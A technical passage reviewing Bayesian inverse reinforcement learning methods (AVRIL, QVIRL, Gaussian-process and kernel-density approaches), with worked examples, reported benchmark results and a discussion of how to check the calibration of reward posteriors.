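*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) replaced sampling with a single optimisation. Its method, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), trains two networks in which each weight is a single value rather than a distribution. The reward encoder, with weights φ, outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q_\phi$ over the reward. The Q-network, with weights θ, outputs one Q-value for each action.

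The usual variational objective would need a separate Q-function, and therefore more planning, for every reward drawn from $q_\phi$. AVRIL uses the same Q-network for all rewards, a step that Chan and van der Schaar themselves call "theoretically suspect". It maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a') \in D} \Big[ \log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(r(s,a))\,\|\,p(r(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big) \Big],$$

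where s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action.

The first term makes the demonstrated actions probable. On its own it would be behavioural cloning, with the Q-values as action scores. The KL term keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior on rewards.

The last term links the two networks. The difference $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$ is the reward implied by the Q-network, and the term is large when the encoder gives that reward a high density. If the Q-network outputs 0.7 for going up from A and 0.8 for then going right from D, the implied reward is 0.7 − 0.72 = −0.02. Training can increase the term by moving the encoder's mean towards −0.02 or by changing its variance. Since λ is finite, the link is a soft constraint, and the encoder may give the implied reward a low density if that improves another term enough.

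AVRIL needs neither a planner nor a simulator. But it evaluates every term only on recorded transitions, so the reward prior doesn't constrain the rewards of actions the expert did not take. The Q-values of those actions appear only in the softmax denominator of the first term. Lowering them always improves the fit, and no other term penalizes this.

### Why AVRIL's reward posterior is too narrow

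If the transition probabilities are known, a complete set of Q-values determines every reward exactly, so all uncertainty about the reward comes from uncertainty about the Q-function. AVRIL removes this uncertainty by choosing one Q-function and tying the encoder to the rewards that function implies. Bajgar and colleagues identify this as the reason AVRIL's posterior is too narrow.

What determines the width that remains? Take a standard normal prior and a state-action pair whose implied reward is 0, so the encoder's best mean is also 0. The part of the objective that depends on the encoder's variance σ² is

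$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)\log \sigma^2,$$

which is largest at σ² = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2 the standard deviation is 0.89, and with λ = 0.9 it is 0.32. From λ = 1 upwards, the objective keeps improving as the distribution shrinks towards a single point.

The best variance depends on λ but not on the number of demonstrations, because a second visit to the same pair adds another copy of both terms. An implied reward further from zero also makes the distribution somewhat wider (0.86 for an implied reward of 1, compared with 0.71 for 0, when λ = 0.5). In their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues found that the posterior stayed close to the prior when λ was too low and nearly collapsed when it was too high. They also note that Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ.

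### QVIRL: a joint distribution over Q-values

Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), the 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues, makes the Q-values uncertain and derives the rewards from them. Its encoder again has fixed weights. For each state-action pair it outputs the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding. A kernel turns the distance between two embeddings into a correlation, so that pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values. The covariance is

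$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_i, Q_j) = \sigma_i\, \sigma_j\, k(e_i, e_j),$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings and k is the kernel. Any set of Q-values then has a joint normal distribution.

Rewards are differences between Q-values, so the correlations have a large effect. Suppose the charger's reward on the six squares has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and everything else is known. The Q-value of going up from A is 0.729 times the charger's reward, and the Q-value of the best action at D is 0.81 times it. The reward for moving to D is the first Q-value minus 0.9 times the second, which is exactly 0 whatever the charger's reward is. A method that treated the two Q-values as independent would give this reward a standard deviation of 0.21, slightly more than the charger's 0.2.

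Correlations also matter within a single state. Adding the same constant to the Q-values of all actions in that state does not change the Boltzmann expert's choices. Demonstrations can therefore determine the difference between two actions' Q-values while leaving their overall level uncertain, and independent distributions over the Q-values cannot represent this.

To recover the rewards, QVIRL needs the distribution of the largest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several normal variables is not itself normal. Clark's approximation, which dates from 1961, replaces it with a normal distribution of matching mean and variance. For two variables X and Y with means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, the mean is

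$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,Y)] = \mu_X \Phi(\nu) + \mu_Y \Phi(-\nu) + \omega\, \varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_X - \mu_Y}{\omega},$$

where ω is the standard deviation of X − Y, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. A similar formula gives the variance. With more actions, the method takes the maximum of the first two, treats it as normal, compares it with the third, and so on.

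For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.564 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Bajgar and colleagues also describe a simpler option, which replaces the distribution of the maximum with that of the action with the highest mean. Here, that would give the next state's value a mean of 0 and, with a discount factor of 0.9, overestimate the preceding step's mean reward by 0.9 × 0.564 ≈ 0.51. The two options give nearly the same result when one action is clearly best.

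After this step, each reward is a weighted difference of normal variables. With a single possible next state, its mean and variance are

$$\mu_r = \mu_Q - \gamma \mu_V, \qquad \sigma_r^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V) + \gamma^2 \sigma_V^2,$$

where V is the approximated maximum. When the transition probabilities are known, QVIRL averages over all next states. Otherwise it usually uses the one next state in the recording. This is exact if actions always have the same outcome, but if the robot skids, a single recording makes an unlucky outcome look like a property of the reward. Many recordings of similar moves reduce the problem.

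### The QVIRL loss

The remaining ingredient is the probability of the expert's action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. No exact formula for this average is known, so Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation studied by Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*. It rewrites the softmax as a combination of pairwise comparisons and averages each comparison separately. ("Mean-field" here refers to this separate averaging, not to independent weights.) The result is

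$$p(a \mid s) \approx \left[\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\frac{-\beta\, m_{aa'}}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{3}{\pi^2}\beta^2 v_{aa'}}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

where $m_{aa'}$ and $v_{aa'}$ are the mean and variance of the gap between the Q-values of a and a′. With no variance this is the ordinary softmax, and more variance pulls the probabilities together. For tiles over wood in the earlier three-floor example, the gap had a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 1.31. The formula gives 66%, close to the 65% from direct averaging.

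With three or more actions, the approximate probabilities may not add up to 1, so Lu and colleagues rescale them. The formula that Bajgar and colleagues print leaves out this step. Sampling Q-values would avoid the formula, but Bajgar and colleagues found that this destabilised training.

QVIRL then minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log p(a \mid s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_r\,\|\,p_r\big),$$

where $q_r$ is the distribution over rewards derived from the Q-values and $p_r$ is the prior on them. The KL divergence compares rewards, so the designer never has to choose a prior for Q-values, which would have to account for everything that can happen later. On a small grid, the method computes it exactly over all state-action pairs at once, including the correlations between their rewards.

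The standard variational objective for weights averages the logarithm of the likelihood, while the QVIRL loss takes the logarithm of each choice's average probability. The difference is modest with few data. For the five choices of tiles over carpet, minimising the QVIRL loss gives the reward gap a mean of 1.66 and a standard deviation of 1.11, compared with 1.78 and 0.95 for the exact posterior.

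However, the uncertainty does not disappear as data accumulate. Suppose the expert makes an unlimited number of these choices and picks tiles 80% of the time. The exact posterior narrows to a single gap of 1.39. The QVIRL loss depends only on the averaged probability, and a larger, uncertain gap predicts 80% just as well as a gap fixed at 1.39. The KL term is lower for the uncertain gap, which has a mean of 1.63 and a standard deviation of 1.12, because it is closer to the prior. In this example, even unlimited data do not let the loss distinguish the expert's randomness from the observer's uncertainty about the reward. Links to other states through the Bellman equation may reduce the effect in larger problems, but the loss itself does not guarantee that the uncertainty vanishes.

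### Why QVIRL needs states the expert did not visit

In a continuous state space, QVIRL cannot evaluate the KL divergence at every state, so it uses batches of transitions. The choice of transitions determines where the prior has any influence.

On the six squares, the demonstrated detour never enters B. If the batches contain only demonstrated transitions, the KL term includes no reward for entering B. The encoder can then lower the Q-value of going right from A without limit, which makes the demonstrated move up more probable without increasing the KL term. If the batch also includes the move from A to B, lowering that Q-value from −0.1 to −10 gains at most 0.17 in log-likelihood, but the implied reward falls from −1 to −10.9. Under a standard normal prior, this adds about 59 to the KL divergence.

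Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend auxiliary transitions. These need not come from the expert, because the Bellman equation holds for any action. They can come from trial runs of the current apprentice policy, other recorded behaviour or randomly chosen states. Trial runs require a simulator or the real environment, and they reach only the places the apprentice currently goes. If neither the expert nor the apprentice visits a region, the network isn't trained there, and its stated uncertainty is again an extrapolation.

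Training on batches also weakens the connection to Bayes' rule. In continuous spaces, QVIRL divides the KL divergence by the number of transitions in the batch and multiplies it by a coefficient, also called λ, that the designer must choose. On two of the continuous tasks, a driving simulator and a lunar lander, training also adjusted the scale and smoothness of the reward prior, so the data partly determined the prior.

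The table compares these methods with the weight posterior described earlier.

| Method | What is uncertain | Planning or simulation | Main approximations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop with a planner | Weights of the reward network | Solves the decision problem for every draw of the weights | Independent normal weights |
| PolicyWalk | Rewards | Evaluates a policy at every step and replans when the best action changes | Finite sampling on a grid of rewards |
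| ValueWalk, small spaces | Q-values, which determine the rewards | No planning, but needs transition probabilities | Finite sampling, smoothed maximum |
| ValueWalk, continuous spaces | Weights of a Q-network | No planning, but needs simulated or recorded next states | Finite sampling, prior evaluated at chosen points, no volume correction |
| AVRIL | Rewards, with one fixed Q-function | None beyond the recorded demonstrations | Single Q-function, separate normal rewards, soft constraint weighted by λ |
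| QVIRL | Q-values, which determine the rewards | No planning, but needs transition probabilities or, preferably, auxiliary transitions | Joint normal Q-values, Clark's maximum, approximate softmax, logarithm of averaged probabilities |

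## Do Bayesian methods learn better behaviour from few demonstrations?

A fair test varies the number of demonstrations and records both the true reward the apprentice policy earns and the probability the model gives to the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, as the inflated rewards on the six squares showed.

### Lunar Lander and highway driving

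Bajgar and colleagues measured both for QVIRL on two simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, the apprentice fires a spacecraft's engines to land between two flags. It sees eight measurements, such as position, speed and tilt. An expert typically earns about 270 points. In Highway, the apprentice drives among other cars for up to 30 seconds and earns at most 30 points. The demonstrations came from a trained agent that chose its actions with Boltzmann probabilities, using β = 3 for the lander and β = 5 for the car.

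The comparison included AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a non-Bayesian method that learns a single Q-function and can compute a reward from it. It also included an ensemble of IQ-Learn networks, to test whether ensembling alone would bring similar benefits. Each result is an average of 10 runs. The runs drew their demonstrations from separate parts of a pool of 800, so the spread between runs partly reflects which demonstrations a method received.

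QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to reach expert-like returns, and its results varied less between runs. All the methods reached the expert's level with 15 trajectories on Lunar Lander and 3 on Highway, though the other methods' results still varied more. On Highway, QVIRL therefore had a higher average return only with one or two demonstrations.

The methods differed more clearly in prediction. After a single trajectory, QVIRL gave held-out expert actions a high likelihood, while the other methods overfitted at first and caught up with more data. Bajgar and colleagues do not exclude the IQ-Learn ensemble from this finding, which suggests that averaging several point estimates was not enough to prevent overfitting.

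However, QVIRL had other advantages besides its uncertain Q-values. The experimenters gave it the β that had generated the demonstrations. They also set the initial standard deviation of its reward prior to 50 on Lunar Lander and 1 on Highway, to roughly match the size of the true rewards. Together, these settings gave QVIRL information about how consistent the expert was, which a cloning network has to learn from the demonstrations. The experimenters also chose the strength of QVIRL's weight decay by trial and error, but they give no tuning details for cloning or IQ-Learn.

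### Similar Atari scores, different likelihoods

The same work tested whether QVIRL can learn from raw images in two Atari games, with 20 expert trajectories for training and 5 held out. The table shows means and standard errors across runs.

| Method | Pong: score | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: score | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
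| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

IQ-Learn scored slightly higher than QVIRL in both games, but the differences are smaller than their standard errors. QVIRL had by far the best likelihoods, but it may not have predicted the expert well. Both games have six actions in their standard versions, so a model that gave every action the same probability would score −ln 6, or −1.79, per action. If the table shows averages per action, as the curves for the other two tasks do, all four methods did worse than this in both games. That would mean QVIRL was overconfident, though less so than the others.

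A model's likelihood can improve without its policy improving. Suppose β = 1 and a method estimates that the first of two actions has a Q-value 5 higher than the second. A point estimate gives the second action a probability of 0.7%, which adds −5.0 to the log-likelihood each time the expert chooses it. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3, QVIRL's formula for averaging over uncertain Q-values raises the probability to 7%, and each such choice adds only −2.7. The first action still has the higher estimated Q-value, so a policy that always takes the best action stays the same.

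A much simpler correction, dividing both of the point estimate's scores by 1.93, would also give 7%. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfident classifiers, divides all of a network's scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. A very large constant makes all the actions equally probable, so with enough held-out data the method could bring any of the baselines to about −1.79 or better. The published comparison uses the baselines' uncorrected scores. Unlike a single constant, a posterior can reduce confidence more in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, but the table doesn't show whether QVIRL's advantage came from this.

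QVIRL also had an informative prior for these games. The prior treats two screens as similar if they match in small image patches, in the motion between frames and in overall layout. The experimenters weighted these comparisons separately for each game and specified by hand which actions resemble each other. Neither cloning nor IQ-Learn uses such a prior.

### AVRIL's results in 2021 and 2026

AVRIL did better in Chan and van der Schaar's own experiments. It reached the demonstrator's level on all three control tasks, though some specialised imitation methods got there with fewer trajectories. The tasks were Lunar Lander and two simpler problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm above a given height). The baselines were behavioural cloning and four other methods that learn without practising in the environment. Each method learned from 1, 3, 7, 10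 or 15 trajectories, keeping only every fifth step on Lunar Lander and every twentieth on the others. Chan and van der Schaar measured each method's average return over 300 episodes and repeated the process 10 times with new trajectories and initial weights. All the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, with individually tuned learning rates.

Chan and van der Schaar also applied AVRIL to intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database, using one-day intervals. One task was to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator, and another combined this decision with antibiotic treatment. AVRIL had the highest accuracy on both, but the differences were small. On the ventilator task, every method had a probability between 0.904 and 0.920 of ranking a ventilated patient above one who was not ventilated. The records contain no true reward, so the test measures agreement with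 the doctors rather than whether patients would do better. It also doesn't vary the number of demonstrations.

Another test used only AVRIL's inferred reward to train a new policy on the medical data. This policy performed slightly worse than AVRIL's own Q-network, but its performance still shows that the reward contained useful information about the doctors' decisions.

Some of AVRIL's performance may come from a penalty that doesn't need a posterior. With a standard normal prior, AVRIL's KL term contains μ²/2, where μ is the mean of the inferred reward. If μ equals the reward implied by the Q-network, this term penalises large values of $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$. One of the baselines, reward-regularised classification (RCAL), adds a penalty on implied rewards to an ordinary imitation method. Chan and van der Schaar say that AVRIL inherits the benefit of such methods.

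In the 2026 results, as in those from 2021, AVRIL reached the expert's level on Lunar Lander with 15 trajectories. It did badly on Pong, where its runs differed widely, with a standard error of 9.7 on a scale from −21 to 21. On random grids, an apprentice that planned with AVRIL's mean reward did worse than a random policy. AVRIL's Q-network trains largely by matching the expert's actions, so it can imitate well even if the reward encoder has learned too little for planning.

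### Gaussian processes as reward priors

Before neural reward models became common, a Gaussian process was the main way to learn a flexible reward from limited data. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used one to replace the weighted sum of features in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel determines how strongly these values vary together. A common choice is

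$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big),$$

where x and x′ are the features of two states. Training also adjusts the coefficients $c_i$, and a coefficient near zero means that the reward hardly depends on that feature.

Suppose σ and all the coefficients are 1, and we know that one state has a reward of 1. A state at distance 1 has a correlation of 0.61 with it, so its expected reward is 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At distance 3, the expected reward is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost back to 1. The model's uncertainty grows with distance from the known state.

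The method of Levine and colleagues, GPIRL, does not use this spread to infer the reward. It chooses a set of representative states, often those the expert visited, and treats their rewards u as unknown. The rewards r of all states follow as the Gaussian process's mean given u. As Levine and colleagues set out on a poster about the method, the objective is

$$\log p(D \mid r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u) + \log p(u, \theta),$$

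where θ contains the kernel's settings, $K_{uu}$ contains the covariances between the representative states, and $K_{ru}$ those between all states and the representative ones. The algorithm finds the u and θ that make this sum largest. The result is a point estimate, and the Gaussian process acts as a smoothness penalty, much as a Gaussian prior on network weights acts as weight decay.

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, likewise searched for the most probable reward. They report that on small numerical problems their apprentice performed better than one trained with an established algorithm, and that their method was less sensitive to the number of observations. In the coloured-objects test described earlier, the Gaussian process also needed fewer demonstrations than a neural network. The methods did not average over a posterior, so these gains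 came from assuming a smooth reward. A stronger assumption can reduce the data needed even further if it is true. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) finds that a linear reward needs fewer examples than a Gaussian-process reward when suitable features are available.

### The link with very wide networks

The convergence of wide Bayesian networks to Gaussian processes, mentioned earlier, follows from a short calculation. Let a network with one hidden layer compute

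$$r(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j h_j(x), \qquad v_j \sim N(0, 1/m),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the output of hidden unit j and all the units have independent random input weights from the same distribution. The reward is then a sum of m independent terms, each with a variance proportional to 1/m. By the central limit theorem, the rewards of any set of states become jointly normal as m grows, and the covariance between two states is the average of $h(x)h(x')$ over the random input weights. Combining this prior with the Boltzmann likelihood gives the same posterior as a very wide Bayesian reward network.

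The architecture determines the kernel, which need not resemble the one above. For ReLU units without biases and with standard normal input weights, the correlation depends only on the angle α between the two feature vectors:

$$\frac{\sin\alpha + (\pi - \alpha)\cos\alpha}{\pi}.$$

The correlation between two states' rewards is 1 if the states lie in the same direction from the origin, however far apart they are, 0.32 if they are at a right angle and 0 if they lie in opposite directions. A demonstration near one state therefore leaves little uncertainty about the reward of a distant state in the same direction, even though the two rewards would be almost uncorrelated under the kernel used by GPIRL. As a result, a wide Bayesian network can give much more confident predictions far from the data than a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel.

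In this limit, the demonstrations change the beliefs about rewards but not which states count as similar. This is a serious weakness on the grid described earlier, where a neighbourhood of nine squares has a positive reward if four are blue and a negative reward if five are. If each square's colour is a feature worth 0 or 1, two neighbourhoods with opposite rewards can differ in only one square, which gives them a correlation of 0.61 under the distance-based kernel. Two neighbourhoods with four blue squares each can differ in eight squares, which gives them a correlation of only 0.02.

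### Deep Gaussian processes

Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) stacked two Gaussian processes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*. The first turns the state's features into new coordinates, and the second turns these coordinates into a reward. Training fits both together, so states with the same reward can end up close to each other in the new coordinates even if their original features are very different.

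The experiments compared the deep model with GPIRL and several methods with linear rewards on the grid with blue squares, a grid of coloured objects and a three-lane highway, where the true reward favours speed except near police cars. On the coloured-objects grid, the deep model had the lowest expected value difference, both on the grid used for the demonstrations and on new grids. On the blue-squares grid, both GPIRL and the deep model were satisfactory in the original environment, but the deep model did much better in new ones. On the highway, the deep model came closest to the optimal policy and was the least likely to speed.

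However, this is only modest evidence about learning from few demonstrations. The maps of inferred rewards come from 64 demonstrations on the coloured grid and 128 on the blue-squares grid, and the speeding result also used 64. On the coloured grid, Jin and colleagues call the improvement obvious when more data became available, so the method's lead was not clearest with the fewest demonstrations. They show standard deviations across independent experiments but do not compare the method with an ordinary deep network.

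Jin and colleagues credit Bayesian training with preventing overfitting. Their method keeps a normal distribution over some variables in the first layer but uses single values for the representative rewards in the second. It predicts rewards in new environments using only point estimates, because averaging would take too much computation. So the better results on new grids cannot come from averaging predictions. They may come from the learned coordinates or from the KL penalty during training.

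### Borrowing from tasks with known rewards

Another way to cope with few demonstrations is to use data from related tasks. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an observer has expert demonstrations from several training tasks and knows the reward function for each. A new expert with an unknown reward function then provides a few demonstrations.

Their method, kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the likelihood from the training tasks instead of computing Q-values. For a candidate reward R, it uses

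$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \sum_j \omega_j(R)\, K_s\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big), \qquad \omega_j(R) = \frac{K_r(R, R_j)}{\sum_l K_r(R, R_l)}.$$

Here $(s_j, a_j)$ is a recorded choice from a training task with reward $R_j$. The kernel $K_s$ is large when two choices are similar, and $K_r$ is large when two reward functions are similar. The estimated likelihood of a choice under $R$ is high if experts with rewards close to $R$ often made similar choices.

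In the cleaning example, suppose the observer has many recordings from two earlier experts with β = 2. The first has a penalty of 1 for entering the wet square B and goes up from A in 84% of cases. The second has no penalty and goes up in 42%. For a candidate penalty of 0.5, the method weights both experts equally and estimates 63%. This is close to the Boltzmann model's 66%, so interpolation works well. For a candidate penalty of 3, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives most of the weight to the first expert and estimates 81%, while the Boltzmann model gives 99.7%. No expert in the training tasks has a penalty that large, and the method cannot extrapolate.

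The most demanding test used a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which 46 measurements describe each patient. A separate network, trained on random samples from the simulator, compressed each patient's state and treatment into three features. The method received demonstrations from four training tasks with known rewards. In four test settings, it had a consistently lower expected value difference than AVRIL, particularly with fewer than 1,000 samples from the new expert. Each sample is one state and one action, not a whole course of treatment.

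Mandyam and colleagues also gave AVRIL a prior based on the training tasks. Compared with this version of AVRIL, their own method had a lower or similar expected value difference and a notably smaller standard error. But the prior used a single mean and variance calculated from all the training rewards, so it could not express that certain states had been good in every task. AVRIL might have done as well with a better prior. They also set AVRIL's hyperparameters to 1, although Bajgar and colleagues later found AVRIL extremely sensitive to one of its settings.

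The true rewards in the sepsis test were weighted sums of the same three features that the method used, so the method started with the right form of reward and had to infer only three weights. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 separate rewards, its posterior mean correctly put the highest reward in the goal corner but was wrong in some other squares.

The concentration theorem for this method makes a narrower promise than the experiments might suggest. Let R* be the true reward and p(· | R) the distribution of states and actions for an expert with reward R. For any ε > 0, the posterior probability of the set

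$$\big\{R : \lVert p(\cdot \mid R) - p(\cdot \mid R^*)\rVert_1 < \varepsilon\big\}$$

approaches 1 as the numbers of samples from the training tasks and from the new task both go to infinity. The training rewards must adequately cover the space of possible rewards, and the prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of the true one. The theorem gives no rate, so it says nothing about five demonstrations or about 1,000 samples. It also applies only to behaviour: if two rewards produce the same distribution of states and actions, the posterior may never separate them.

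### Does the posterior deserve the credit?

QVIRL provides the best evidence that the posterior helps, because its predictions average over uncertain Q-values. But its advantages over the baselines also include a reward prior, the true β and, in the recommended setup, transitions from sources other than the expert. Testing the posterior separately would require a version of the same network that keeps these advantages but removes the uncertainty.

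Such a control would output one Q-value for each action and use the Bellman equation to compute the implied rewards. It would penalise these rewards according to the same prior and train on the same transitions. The experimenters would tune its weight decay, end training when predictions on held-out data stop improving, and apply temperature scaling before comparing likelihoods. If QVIRL still earned more reward after one to three demonstrations, the posterior would be the likely reason. None of the studies above reports this comparison, and neither does the limit-order-book study.

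It is difficult to tune the baseline fairly when demonstrations are scarce. Bajgar and colleagues had 100 evaluation trajectories for each of the two control tasks, but someone with a single demonstration has no other trajectory for choosing the weight decay or deciding when to stop training. Holding back part of that demonstration leaves less for training, and neighbouring steps are too similar to provide an independent test. The settings could instead be chosen on related tasks, but this brings in outside information, much as a prior does.

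Bayesian methods may have an advantage here because they can use the demonstrations to choose the strength of the prior. The marginal likelihood p(D) averages the fit over all rewards that a prior allows, so it favours a prior that is flexible enough to explain the demonstrations but no more flexible than necessary. On Lunar Lander and Highway, QVIRL adjusts its prior through its own loss, which is only loosely related to p(D). Adjusting the prior during training hurt Blundell and colleagues' image classifiers, so a fixed prior would be a useful second control.

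## Do the stated uncertainties match the true errors?

A learned policy may choose the best action in every state even though the model's credible intervals for the rewards are far too narrow. Checking the intervals requires the true rewards, so researchers do it in simulation.

Coverage, the share of true rewards inside the 90% intervals, does not measure how wide the intervals are. The posterior's log-density at the true reward accounts for width. If the true reward is 1 above the posterior mean, a normal posterior with a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.4. A standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the score to −11.8 because the posterior is too narrow for an error of that size, and a standard deviation of 10 lowers it to −3.2 because the posterior is too wide.

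On small problems, a long run of a sampling method comes close to the exact posterior, so one can also measure how far a faster method's posterior is from that result. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, this is the difference between their means. Both methods use the same demonstrations, so the distance reflects the faster method's errors, not misleading demonstrations.

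### The test on 100 random grids

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) applied all of these measures to 100 random 8 × 8 grids. Each square had a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The agent could stay put or move in four directions, and a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. A Boltzmann expert with β = 2 supplied five demonstrations of five steps each, which covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. ValueWalk, the sampling method, produced 5,000 samples as the reference for the two variational methods, QVIRL and AVRIL.

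| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk's policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

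QVIRL matched ValueWalk on coverage and log-density but did less well on total variation distance, shown in the last row. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions. Here it compares the action probabilities that each method predicts after averaging over its posterior. QVIRL differed from the reference by 21 percentage points, not much less than AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues also infer, from policies that plan for bad outcomes, that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less well than its mean.

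AVRIL was clearly overconfident. Its intervals contained the truth only 52% of the time, the same rate as correctly centred intervals 43% as wide as they should be. But distributions that narrow would have a log-density of about −3.8, so AVRIL's −7.57 suggests that its distributions were much narrower than that in some squares. Its means were also biased towards the prior.

QVIRL's own developers ran this comparison, but they took steps to help AVRIL. They gave it the transition probabilities, which the original method doesn't use, and trained its rewards on all squares instead of only the demonstrated ones. They also chose λ, the strength of the link between AVRIL's two networks, to minimise the Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk's posterior on 10 separate grids. In practice, tuning λ this way would require already having that better posterior.

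A small decrease in λ can take AVRIL from the collapse described earlier to a posterior close to the prior. On a 3 × 3 grid, the sampled rewards had standard deviations between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight of the nine squares. With λ = 0.2, it was below 0.2 in five squares, and with λ = 0.1 the posterior was essentially the prior.

A method that returned the prior would do well on some of these measures. On the 8 × 8 grids, it would cover 90% of the true rewards and have an average log-density of −2.52. ValueWalk and QVIRL improved the log-density by only 0.09 and 0.08, about the gain from narrowing every standard deviation by 8%. Five short demonstrations gave little information about most squares, so accurate intervals had to be almost as wide as the prior's. AVRIL with λ = 0 would return the prior, so the tuned λ was far from the best value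 for coverage or log-density.

### Why an exact posterior passes the test

The simulator first draws a reward function from the prior, then draws demonstrations from the expert model. Bayes' rule allows the same pairs to arise in the opposite order:

$$p(r)\,p(D \mid r) = p(D)\,p(r \mid D).$$

Given the demonstrations, the true reward is therefore a random draw from the exact posterior, so any interval with 90% posterior probability contains it 90% of the time. This holds even for an unrealistic prior or expert model, as long as the simulator and the method share both. For this reason, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, limit the guarantee to whether the posterior was computed correctly. AVRIL's 52.1% coverage shows that it approximates the posterior badly, but QVIRL's 90.1% is not evidence that real experts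 follow the Boltzmann model or that real rewards resemble the prior.

The grids do not quite meet the conditions. Bajgar and colleagues made a random tenth of the squares terminal, then also made the tenth with the highest rewards terminal. The methods know which squares are terminal, and just over half of those have rewards in the top tenth, but the prior treats them like any other square. This may explain why ValueWalk's coverage is slightly below 90% (its standard error is 0.4 points). Sampling error could also explain it, since even a long run gives only a finite number of samples. The 2022 paper *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a confidence bound to percentiles estimated from sampled rewards to account for this error.

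The guarantee is also only an average over the prior, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out. Suppose an unknown quantity has an N(0, 1) prior, and we measure it once with normal noise of variance 1. The exact 90% posterior interval extends 1.16 on either side of the posterior mean. It contains the true value 98% of the time if that value is 0, but only 63% of the time if it is 2, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. This matters for rewards because a planner's choices depend most on the unusual ones, such as a goal or a hazard, and coverage across all 64 squares can be high even when coverage of those few is poor.

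### Failures that coverage misses

Coverage checks cannot detect a method that just returns the prior, a failure that *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) calls realistic. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that comparing likelihoods can expose it. The tester draws a true reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations from it, draws rewards from the method's posterior, and counts how many of these draws explain the demonstrations less well than the true reward. If the posterior is exact, the true reward is equally likely to have any rank among the draws.

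In the cleaning example, the expert moves up from the start with probability 84% if the wet floor carries a penalty and 42% if it doesn't. Suppose the simulator picks one of these hypotheses at random and records one move, and the method then draws a hypothesis from the distribution it returns. When the draw differs from the truth, the true hypothesis fits the recorded move better than the drawn one 71% of the time if the method returns the prior, and 50% of the time if it returns the exact posterior.

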